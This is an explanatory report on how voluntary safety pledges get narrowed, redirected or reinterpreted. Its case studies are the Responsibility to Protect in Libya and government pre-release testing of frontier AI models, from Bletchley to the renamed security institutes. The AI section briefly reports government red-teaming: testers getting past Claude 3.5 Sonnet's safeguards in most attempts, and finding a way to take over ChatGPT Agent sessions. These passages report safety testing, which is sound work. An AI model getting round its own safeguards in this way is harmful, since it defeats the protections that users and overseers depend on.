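# How voluntary safety commitments change meaning during implementation

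## What a voluntary commitment is and how its meaning can change

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. AI companies have promised to test their models before release and to limit how armed forces may use them, and governments have promised to protect civilians from mass atrocities. A soft norm is a standard of conduct that a group of states or companies accepts without any legal duty to follow it. Voluntary commitments are often made under soft norms, as when several companies sign a common text at a summit and each makes its own promise under the shared standard.

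The wording of a voluntary commitment only partly determines what it requires. Someone has to decide, often months or years after the signing, what a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" means for a particular product, and that interpretation may differ from what the signatories or the public first understood.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as combining precise wording, binding obligation and delegation. Delegation means that a third party, such as a court, has the authority to interpret and apply the rules. An arrangement becomes softer as any of these three elements weakens, and states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements. Even a very detailed promise by a company can therefore be soft, because nobody outside the company can compel it to act.

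### Why the texts are vague

Negotiators have good reasons to leave a text vague. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek (2007), in *The Politics of International Norms*, point out that a vague norm maximizes the number of parties willing to agree and lets each party keep its own interpretation, which makes a breach hard to establish. Some norms are adopted precisely because they mean different things to different signatories, who postpone their disagreement rather than resolve it.

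Their example is subsidiarity, the European Union's principle that decisions belong at the lowest possible level of government. The member states adopted it at the Maastricht summit. For more than a decade afterwards, the European Commission, the member states, the regions and the European Court of Justice fought over what it required, and the result eventually favored the member states. This happened even though the EU has treaties and a court. A voluntary commitment has neither, so there is even less to stop disputes over its meaning from reopening.

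Precise wording also has drawbacks. *On the meaning(s) of norms* (Linsenmaier, Schmidt and Spandler, 2021) reviews research on "constructive ambiguity", the use of open wording to hold together parties who would not sign a more precise text. One study it cites found that states attach more reservations (formal statements exempting themselves from part of a treaty) to human rights treaty provisions that create precise obligations. Other scholars see imprecision mainly as a danger, because it makes a breach harder to prove and therefore harder to punish. Both views can be right, since vague wording can help parties reach an agreement but make it harder to enforce later.

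Some vagueness is unintentional, because drafters cannot foresee every case. In her 2025 book *The Politics of International Norms*, the political scientist Anette Stimmer draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that every general rule has a "core of certainty" and a "penumbra of doubt". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, was drafted before the internet allowed governments to watch people abroad on a mass scale, so it left open whether the right to privacy reaches across borders. A promise about AI models is written before anyone knows what the next models will be able to do, so from the start there are many cases where it is unclear how the promise applies.

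### Agreeing on words and carrying them out

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on how international norms change practice, Betts and Orchard (2014) separate two processes that earlier research tended to treat as one. In institutionalization, the parties agree on a norm and write it down in a declaration, code or policy. In implementation, which comes later, someone turns the agreed words into decisions, procedures and conduct. For states, Betts and Orchard place institutionalization at the international level and implementation at the domestic level. They draw the distinction because states that have institutionalized the same norm to the same degree can end up with radically different practice, which studying institutionalization alone cannot explain.

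They also treat institutionalization and implementation as separate phases of political dispute. During institutionalization, the parties argue about whether to have a norm and how to phrase it. In their work on subsidiarity, van Kersbergen and Verbeek argue that adopting the norm has itself changed the dispute by the time of implementation. Adoption may have given new actors a legitimate voice, changed what the existing actors want or shifted their calculations. Different people are often involved, too. In a company, executives announce a policy, and safety staff, lawyers and product managers later work out how it applies to a given model.

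Contestation is open or tacit dispute over what a norm means, when it applies or whether it is valid. It need not be deliberate. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, describe parties who sincerely believe they share an understanding of a norm until one of them applies it. They consider implementation especially prone to such disputes. Contestation also has no natural end. Betts and Orchard (2014), in *Conclusions*, describe it as a cycle that can repeat, with experience at home feeding back into the international debate. They add that complex norms, which contain a range of prescriptions, tend to begin as informal principles. AI safety testing looks like a complex norm because it involves choices about methods, timing, thresholds and consequences.

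Implementation also differs from compliance. Drawing on Betts and Orchard's volume, Crowley-Vigneau (2020) defines implementation in *Norm Implementation* as a process that furthers the adoption of a new norm, and compliance as following an existing one. She also reports their view that a norm's meaning takes shape during implementation because the international wording is often imprecise. If so, whoever implements a vague promise also sets the standard by which others will judge whether it was kept.

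Who holds that power varies. *Persistence of Alternate Endings* (Stimmer, 2025) uses an existing distinction between being "in authority", or having the legitimate power to decide, and being "an authority", or having expertise that others respect. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are in authority on many questions of war and peace. When states delegate interpretation to a court or a fact-finding mission, they put an expert in authority, and the argument is then partly about whether that expert is competent. A company is normally in authority over its own pledge. An outside laboratory that tests the company's models may be an authority on biological weapons but have no say over the release date.

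### Frames, claims and four outcomes

*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) offers a way to classify disputes about norms. It treats a norm as an argument with two parts. The frame is the norm-based justification, and the behavioral claim is the conclusion about what to do. In Stimmer's example, one state tells another that it should stop waterboarding (claim) because torture is prohibited (frame). Other states may accept both parts, only one, or neither.

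Suppose an AI company pledges, "we will test dangerous models before release." A new model is nearly ready, and the company and its critics disagree about it. Stimmer distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the two sides agree on the frame and whether they agree on the claim.

| | They agree on the frame | They disagree on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the claim | Norm clarification: both sides accept that the pledge covers this model and that the launch must wait for tests | Norm neglect: both sides accept a delay, but critics cite the pledge and the company cites its duty to sell a reliable product |
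| They disagree on the claim | Norm recognition: both sides accept that the pledge covers this model, but differ on whether a week of in-house testing is enough | Norm impasse: the company denies that the pledge covers this model and launches it; critics insist that it does and want the launch stopped |

Stimmer's own cases come from international law. The example of clarification is a 2001 clash between the United States and Brazil over whether measures to widen access to HIV medicines broke trade rules on patents. The US dropped its case, and a declaration agreed at Doha established that HIV/AIDS counts as a public health crisis and that governments may license cheaper copies of medicines. The long dispute over the UN's list of terrorism suspects is an example of recognition. The Security Council and the European Court of Justice both came to accept that people on the list deserve due process,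 but the Council favors an ombudsperson and the Court favors judicial review. The dispute over Scarborough Shoal, in the South China Sea, is an example of neglect because China went along with a practical arrangement without citing any rule that would explain it. Kosovo is an impasse because the US recognized its statehood as a unique case, while Russia rejects both the statehood and the idea that the case is unique.

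The outcomes differ in how long they last. In earlier work on policy debates, Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argued that a dispute settles, at least for a while, once the parties accept the claim. Stimmer argues that the frame matters more for norms. Parties who agree only on an action can each remember a different reason for it, so their agreement binds nobody in the next similar case. If they agree that a norm applies, there are fewer things they can respectably do next. In the invented example, a critic who wins a delay without an admission that the pledge applies has won very little for the next model.

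Stimmer's findings on stability are less certain to hold for voluntary promises. She studied well-established binding law, partly because states feel strong pressure to apply it consistently, and she relied on what governments did and said in public. With a company's pledge, fewer people expect consistency, and fewer can see the reasoning because much of the argument takes place inside the company. Her scheme still helps to identify what people disagree about.

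### Narrowing, redirection and reinterpretation

Narrowing makes a commitment cover fewer actors, risks or situations, or demand less. Redirection makes it serve a different aim from the one first stated. Reinterpretation changes what people take the same words to require. These categories overlap because narrowing and redirection are results, and both reinterpretation and editing the text can produce them. The testing pledge is short enough to show this term by term.

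The first thing that can change is who does the testing. Suppose the company brings in outside specialists in the pledge's first year, but in the second year the team that built the model runs the tests. The word "we" covers both arrangements, so this is a reinterpretation. It also narrows the commitment, because it removes an independent check. If a defense ministry takes over the testing, mainly to learn whether the model would give its own forces an advantage, the change is a redirection. The pledge's stated aim was to protect the public from a dangerous product, and the tests now serve a different aim, even if they are more thorough than before.

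The word "dangerous" is more open to interpretation. When announcing the pledge, a company spokesperson might mention fraud, self-harm and biological weapons. If an internal guideline later defines a dangerous model as one that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company no longer has to test a model that encourages vulnerable users to hurt themselves, even though the pledge's published wording hasn't changed. If the company had written "models that pose a biological weapons risk" into the pledge itself, the narrowing would be just as large but much easier to notice.

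The meaning of "release" depends on what the company sells and how. It could mean a public launch, a preview for a thousand business customers, the publication of the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) or the first time the company's own employees use the model in their work. If the company doesn't count previews as releases, it can test after thousands of people already have access. Counting internal use makes the commitment stricter, because the company must then test much earlier than most readers of the pledge would have expected. The meaning can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a company moves from occasional launches to continuous small updates, a promise tied to "release" may no longer cover changes to the product.

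The pledge also doesn't specify what the company must do if a model fails the test. Read literally, it commits the company only to testing, though many readers would assume that the company must also hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. The company might delay the launch, add safeguards and test again, or publish the bad result and launch anyway. It might also adopt an escape clause, a provision that lets the promising party relax a commitment under stated conditions, and launch because a competitor has already released something similar. In Stimmer's terms, the parties may well agree on the frame, that the pledge applies, and still disagree widely on the claim.

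Narrowing a norm can weaken or strengthen it. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn have argued that narrowing weakens a norm because the parties then share a commitment in fewer situations. Stimmer replies that more of the actors who matter may accept a narrower norm, and that this can make up for the lost scope. When the Security Council gave up part of its discretion over the terrorism list to the ombudsperson, suspects brought fewer lawsuits and courts became more willing to accept the authority the Council kept. Similarly, a testing pledge limited to biological weapons could restrain companies more than a sweeping one, if ten rivals all apply the narrow pledge in the same way but would each interpret the sweeping one as they like. This reasoning fails once the norm no longer covers the core cases on which everyone had agreed. Wider acceptance of a testing pledge would be no use, for example,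 if a company launched a model that could obviously help weapon builders and ran no tests.

### Breach, repeal and change of meaning

Suppose a company has committed to testing any model it considers dangerous before launch. If it launches such a model untested, it has broken the commitment, but the commitment still stands and critics can quote it against the company. If it announces that it no longer intends to test, it has withdrawn the commitment, and critics must argue that it was wrong to do so. If the commitment's meaning changes, the company says it is still keeping its promise, which may be true under the reading it now uses. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek criticize earlier scholarship for overlooking this possibility and assuming that actors either obey a norm they have adopted or disregard it.

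The line between breaching a norm and reinterpreting it can blur. Stimmer uses the term covert exceptionalism for cases in which an actor publicly affirms a norm while hiding conduct that is hard to reconcile with it, a pattern other scholars call decoupling. Her example is President George W. Bush's repeated assurance that the United States does not torture, which he gave without saying which interrogation methods counted as torture. Such conduct begins as a concealed breach, but if others learn of it and keep quiet, their silence casts doubt on the earlier consensus, and the breach can slowly become an accepted reading of the norm.

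A commitment can also become more demanding. Van Kersbergen and Verbeek expect a renewed dispute to make a norm either more precise or even vaguer, and either could happen to each term of the testing pledge. Those carrying it out might lower the threshold for "dangerous", give outside testers the right to publish, or accept that a failed test blocks the launch.

The text of a commitment and the company's conduct can change separately. A company may rewrite its policy to match what its staff have already done for a year, which changes little in practice. It may also leave the policy alone while its staff quietly start to test less. Anyone who saved the old version can detect an edit, but a change in conduct is much harder to detect when the text stays the same. Finding one usually takes internal records, a disclosure by the company or an outsider with access.

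## The Responsibility to Protect: a soft norm applied in Libya

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) is the norm that each state must protect its own population from mass atrocities, and that other states should help, or as a last resort intervene, when a government fails to do so. Governments adopted it at a United Nations summit in 2005. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorized military force to protect civilians in Libya, and the air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow the government. Diplomats and scholars still disagree about whether the campaign applied the norm or used it for another purpose.

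### What governments accepted in 2005

The norm came out of the failures of the 1990s. The UN did not stop the genocide in Rwanda or the massacre at Srebrenica, and many states condemned NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo as a breach of the ban on the use of force. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, Secretary-General Kofi Annan then challenged governments to find common ground, and Canada set up an international commission, which published *The Responsibility to Protect* in 2001. The commission argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's own people, and that other states have a "residual responsibility" when a government is unwilling or unable to protect them. It also proposed criteria for judging when military force is justified. Governments later adopted a text by consensus, as Sulyok (2014) notes in *Interpretative Challenges in the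 2005 World Summit Outcome*, but they left those criteria out of it.

That text consists of two paragraphs in a General Assembly resolution. Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for protecting its own people from genocide, ethnic cleansing, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The governments added, "We accept that responsibility and will act in accordance with it." Paragraph 139, which covers atrocities abroad, is more guarded. The governments accepted a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. They made a weaker commitment on force, declaring only that they were "prepared to take collective action, in a timely and decisive manner". They would act through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means proved inadequate and national authorities "manifestly" failed to protect their people.

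In paragraph 139, governments say they are prepared to act case by case, but they do not promise to act. The paragraph also gives no one permission to act without the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. Governments left open what an intervening force may try to achieve, when it must stop and who checks that it keeps to its purpose. The United Nations describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment that rests on existing legal obligations, such as the duty to prevent and punish genocide. The Secretary-General's 2009 report on putting them into practice, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, divided the norm into three "pillars": the state's own duty, international assistance, and a timely and decisive response.

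### The authorization of March 2011

When Libyans rose against Muammar Qadhafi in February 2011, his forces attacked them. The Security Council imposed sanctions and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, but the attacks continued. By mid-March Qadhafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the main rebel city. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. On March 17 the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

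The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) reproduces the resolution, whose decisive words are in paragraph 4. The Council authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", but ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form". It recalled the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population in the preamble, but did not cite the international responsibility in paragraph 139 of the summit text anywhere in the resolution. It also demanded a ceasefire and stressed the need for a political solution.

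Unlike the 2005 paragraphs, Resolution 1973 was binding law, but it gave the intervening states a permission, and they largely decided how far it reached. They had to report their measures to the Secretary-General, who would report to the Council within seven days and then monthly. The Council set no end date and did not define when civilians would count as safe. Tightening the mandate later would have required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed.

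Several governments recognized this problem before the bombing began. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the limits of the engagement would be. India's representative also said it was unclear who would carry out the measures, and China's said that specific questions had not been answered. Brazil's ambassador feared that force might end up "causing more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to protect. Those who voted in favor stressed that the sole objective was to protect civilians, but the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, also said that the Council had acted to ensure that democracy prevailed. Germany's ambassador, who abstained, thought the Council meant to tell Qadhafi to give up power immediately.

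*Implementation in practice* (Bode and Karlsrud, 2019) examines UN peacekeeping, where a similarly ambiguous aim led to nearly the opposite result. Most recent missions have had a mandate to protect civilians, often by force if necessary, yet a 2014 UN report found that peacekeepers had routinely avoided using force to do so. A mandate to protect civilians can therefore lead to very little force or a great deal, depending on who carries it out.

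### From Benghazi to the fall of the government

Britain and France were both proponents of the norm, who argued for it and helped get it adopted, and implementers, who decided in practice what it required. Juppé told the Council that France had worked with Britain, the United States and others on the resolution. In written evidence to Parliament in 2015, the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office described a decision to "shape and secure" the resolution and then play a leading role in the intervention. Canada, which had set up the 2001 commission, supplied the general who commanded NATO's operation, Charles Bouchard.

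In the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Lord Richards, the head of the British armed forces at the time, said that the initial plan was to evacuate non-combatants and then to keep Benghazi from falling. The British military plan then included a pause, in which politicians could seek a ceasefire and try to negotiate with Qadhafi. If talks failed and civilians were still in danger, the campaign could resume. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and events moved too fast for the idea to get much support in London. Richards said that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other", because people concluded that protecting civilians meant confronting the government and probably changing it. By April, he said, "we were all focused on regime change".

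In *Joint article on Libya*, published on April 15, Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and added, "It is not to remove Qadhafi by force." They also wrote that he "must go and go for good", and that NATO had to maintain its operations "so long as Qadhafi is in power". The journalist Shackle (2011), in *Obama, Sarkozy and Cameron*, called the article their first explicit statement that they sought regime change. The leaders kept the legal purpose separate from their political goal, but they made the end of the military operation depend on that goal. Under the article's terms, even a full retreat by Qadhafi's troops would not have ended the campaign if he had stayed in office.

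The campaign continued into the autumn. A few British officers worked with the rebels behind the front, and according to Richards, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar played a major part in the ground operation. The rebels took Tripoli in August and captured Qadhafi in October. He died the same day.

### Protection or regime change

The British government has never accepted that it exceeded the mandate. In 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee criticized it for letting a mission to protect civilians grow into a policy of regime change. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* reported the government's reply that its objective had "remained clear at all times", that its actions had undoubtedly saved lives and that it had been appropriate to strike military sites. The argument that it stayed within the mandate depends on the word "necessary". Qadhafi had threatened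 a merciless attack on Benghazi, and his forces were besieging Misrata and shelling other towns. Cameron and colleagues argued that a settlement which kept him in power would expose the towns that had resisted him to "a fearful vengeance". On this view, removing Qadhafi's government was a way of protecting civilians if the government itself was the threat.

The official account of when the policy changed is less convincing. According to a committee statement in Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions*, the government said its thinking had moved to regime change only in June 2011, once Qadhafi's government had "lost all legitimacy". In response, the committee pointed to the April article. Britain's ambassador had already told the Security Council on March 17 that the Libyan government had lost legitimacy.

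Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, accused NATO of going beyond it. So did governments that had been more sympathetic, including South Africa, which had voted for the resolution. Stuenkel (2012), in *Dilma's chance to promote RWP in the UN General Assembly*, reports that Brazil, India and South Africa accused France, Britain and the United States of using the resolution as an excuse for regime change. Brazil, India and South Africa also complained that Western diplomats had brushed aside their questions about the military action after the vote. This complaint would be valid even if every air strike was lawful, because the Council had authorized the campaign on behalf of all its members and some of them could not find out how it was being run.

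Defenders of the campaign see a reinterpretation, in which the aim stayed the same but needed stronger means than anyone had expected. Critics say protection became a pretext for a different aim, which would make the change a redirection. Their best evidence is the rejected pause, since a ceasefire after Benghazi would have tested whether civilians could be safe without a change of government. Richards thought Britain could probably have insisted on some kind of ceasefire, but he also said the decision was not entirely in its hands, because the rebels had the momentum and saw no need to stop. Qadhafi might also have refused to negotiate, so the evidence is not conclusive. The early concern for Benghazi appears to have been sincere, but within a month the intervening governments had greatly widened what protection required, without returning to the Council for approval.

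### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

Brazil tried to settle the norm's meaning after it had been applied in Libya. Brazil had traditionally opposed intervention, as Sustainable Security's *Brazil and the “Responsibility While Protecting” Initiative* (2016) points out, but the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2015) dates a change to 2004, when Brazil took a leading role in the UN operation in Haiti. In September 2011 President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly that people talked a great deal about the responsibility to protect and very little about responsibility while protecting. Brazil circulated a concept note that November.

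Brazil listed the main principles in a concept note for a debate it held at the UN in February 2012. States should favor prevention and exhaust all peaceful means of protecting civilians before using force. The Security Council must authorize any military action, which must be limited in scope and time. Brazil also asked the Council to monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions. In Libya, a time limit would have made the intervening governments seek fresh approval, which Russia or China could have blocked. The requirement to exhaust peaceful means could also have endangered civilians in Benghazi, because Qadhafi's troops were close to the city when the Council voted.

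Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, welcomed the proposal. In *Statement by Gareth Evans at the February 2012 UN General Assembly* (2012), he said that Brazil was questioning the Council's working methods and not the norm itself, whose basic elements had almost universal support. A legal critique, *The Responsibility to Protect and the Responsibility While Protecting*, objected that Brazil had mixed the law on when states may use force with the law on how they must fight, possibly harming both.

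The Council adopted neither the criteria nor the monitoring procedure, so the proposal failed to bind future interveners. The subtitle of the article *Brazil's Responsibility while Protecting* raises the question of whether it was a failed attempt at norm innovation. Brazil itself kept to the cautious reading. In a statement to the UN, the Government of Brazil (2014) called non-coercive means the most effective way to protect civilians and said the first consideration should be "not making matters worse". It emphasized development, food security and the eradication of poverty.

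### "Soft contestation" by the norm's friends

Governments that support a norm can also change it, often with less publicity. Knapp and Fritzler (2025), in *'Soft Contestation' of the Responsibility to Protect*, used interviews and content analysis to trace how Canadian and Swedish diplomacy had changed since 2000. Both countries pioneered the norm but have since retreated from leading on it. They looked at "applicatory" contestation, meaning disputes over whether a norm applies to a situation and what it requires there. The volume containing the study, *Contestation in Prism* (Lucenti, Ducci and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this with "validity" contestation, which disputes the norm itself. Earlier research had found applicatory disputes less damaging and sometimes helpful, because people who argue about how to apply a norm still accept that it binds them.

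Knapp and Fritzler are less reassuring. They found that Canada and Sweden still pay lip service to their early role but now practice "soft contestation", replacing parts of the norm with elements from related norms. The substitutes make it easier to get things done because they lack the political baggage, but Knapp and Fritzler conclude that replacing parts of the norm weakens it by narrowing its scope.

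*R2P Niche Diplomacy and Norm Development in Times of Politicization* (2023) uses speeches and interviews to examine Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden from 2017 to 2022. Denmark continued to support initiatives in the norm's name, while Sweden and the Netherlands gave priority to holding perpetrators accountable. According to the study, explicit support should strengthen the norm in the long term. Pursuing the same agenda without naming the norm may bring quicker results, but it makes the norm narrower and more contested.

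Both studies concern a few wealthy Western democracies, and neither can easily separate the effect of quieter diplomacy from the damage the intervention in Libya had already done. Swedish and Dutch diplomats may have avoided the phrase because it had become toxic, in which case that damage partly caused their silence. The narrowing still matters because paragraph 139 was about protecting people while they were still in danger. Trials can punish the people responsible for a massacre and perhaps deter others, but they usually come too late for its victims.

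### What the norm required after Libya

Governments did not rewrite or repeal the 2005 paragraphs. The General Assembly adopted a further resolution on the norm in 2021, and the United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* lists reports by the Secretary-General from 2024 and 2025. In Stimmer's terms, this is norm recognition, because most governments still accept the frame but disagree about the claim (what to do). The same was true on March 17, 2011, when the abstaining governments affirmed the need to protect civilians but would not endorse the proposed use of force.

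The supporters' quieter diplomacy comes closer to norm neglect. If governments agree to collect evidence against war criminals without mentioning the Responsibility to Protect, they agree on a claim but leave out the frame. The evidence may well lead to convictions, but the agreement is no reason to expect the same governments to act when the next atrocity begins.

The norm still required governments to protect their own populations. On action abroad, states agreed most firmly about prevention and assistance. Force remained possible with the Council's approval, but after Libya states agreed less about when the norm called for it, and even measures short of force became harder to justify. In February 2011 the Council had imposed sanctions on Libya and referred it to the International Criminal Court. By 2015, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, opponents of the same measures against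 Syria were citing the Libyan campaign. The ministry judged that resolution 1973 had made no significant difference to the Council's decisions overall. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Russia, as an ally of the Syrian government, did have other reasons to block action.

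## Testing by governments before release: from the Bletchley summit to the security institutes

The governments and AI companies that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed that governments should have a part in testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Until then, almost nobody but the developers had checked these models for dangerous abilities. The agreement did not authorize any action, whereas in Libya the Security Council had authorized force and left the intervening governments to decide how far the authorization reached. Britain and the United States set up institutes to do the testing and later took the word "safety" out of their names. In June 2026 the US government went well beyond the agreement with an order that made Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw two models it had already released.

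### What the participants agreed

On the first day of the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the promise and risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China reached the testing agreement. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government, as chair, published the result in *Safety Testing* (2023).

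The participants recognized the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments recognized "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

Developers kept the responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing". Each government took on the looser task of seeing that someone outside the company also tested the models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models were developed in the United States, so this task fell mostly to the US government. Governments also planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They did not promise to share the models themselves, so a British institute would need the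 company's consent to test an American model.

The text gives no government the power to delay or block a release. It sets no minimum period of access, does not define the next generation of models and does not specify what a developer must do if a model fails. The UK government's press release nevertheless presented the agreement as a move away from responsibility for judging safety "sitting solely with the companies". Sunak (2023) spoke of "giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. The press release is accurate if "solely" means that others would now look at the models too, but the companies still decided what to release.

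### From a shared objective to agreements on access

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute planned evaluations in four areas: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of human control.

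Companies were slow to give access. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the UK institute test their models before release. Some worried about facing separate tests in every country. Anthropic then gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. The British testers shared their results with the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

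The two institutes published their first joint evaluation that November. They had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and had also tried to get around its built-in safeguards. The US testers succeeded in most of their attempts. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. Anthropic had released the model about a month before the report came out. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December, also after the model's release.

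Some tests led to repairs. In 2025, OpenAI said that American government testers had found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had early access to the product, but they found these flaws in the released version. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards.

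By May 2026 the US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, says that some of the evaluations covered unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. NIST did not identify the evaluations or say how long the testers had for each. It described the expected effect on companies as "voluntary product improvements".

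In these years, the institutes made the Bletchley wording more concrete but no more binding. Testing "before" deployment came to mean that specialists at a government institute worked on an actual model before its launch. If the results were bad, the institute discussed them with the developer.

### Safety becomes security

The summits changed their emphasis first. The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit". In Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the "AI Action Summit", and India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

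About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Neither refusal withdrew anything agreed at Bletchley. The Paris statement praised the safety work of both the Bletchley summit, which was Britain's initiative, and the Seoul summit.

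The new names followed within the year.

| Body | Original name | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by October 2026) |
| Network of national institutes | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

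Britain announced its change days after the Paris summit. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing little work on bias.

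In Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the new name by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed center was to evaluate demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained two tasks with no counterpart in the Bletchley text. It would assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

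The latest American name has less to do with testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Whether the work changed with the name

In Britain the written mandate changed more than the research did. The 2023 paper had included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy among the subjects to evaluate, and the institute reported some early work on bias in February 2024. By May 2024, nine months before it was renamed, its published test results covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards. Its research agenda of May 2025 kept those subjects and added criminal misuse. It also kept work on societal resilience, how AI influences people, and alignment, meaning research into making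 models pursue the aims their developers intend. In December 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published a large study in *Science* on political persuasion by chatbots, a subject that is hard to describe as security in any narrow sense.

Loss of control, the most contested of the original four areas, also remained part of the institute's work. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter suggests that the institute had not narrowed its work to hackers and terrorists.

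The American change went further. In 2024 the institute said its mission was to advance the science of AI safety. In March 2025, before the renaming, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The instructions still addressed bias, but the concern had moved from discrimination to politics. The center's best-known publication of that year, an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compared its models with American ones on ability, cost, security and their tendency to repeat Chinese government narratives. The comparison helps officials decide whether an agency may use a Chinese model. It also serves the aim of competing with China, an aim the participants at Bletchley did not mention.

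Some technical projects continued through all of this. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The center and the company Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025, when the US body was still a safety institute, and published the test after the second renaming. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have harmful uses. The tests that governments called for in 2023 include measuring how far a model helps a novice with dangerous chemistry.

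Publication suffered more. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the center had stopped releasing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The center had no permanent head, as its director had lost the job in April within days of being hired and a successor had resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that staff were now giving informal reports to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its conclusions, while others quoted by the AP think closer ties to the president might bring it prominence and money. The public can no longer see enough of the center's work to compare it with the published tests of 2024.

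### Did "security" narrow the work or protect it?

Critics said the focus on "security" left out a whole class of victims. When Britain announced the new name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. A benefits system that wrongly flags disabled claimants as fraudsters harms people even though no one is attacking them, so an institute that looks for attackers will miss that harm. The Bletchley participants had named "societal" risks alongside national security. In this report's terms, dropping bias is a narrowing of the commitment, and the American instruction to watch over competition and foreign regulation is a redirection.

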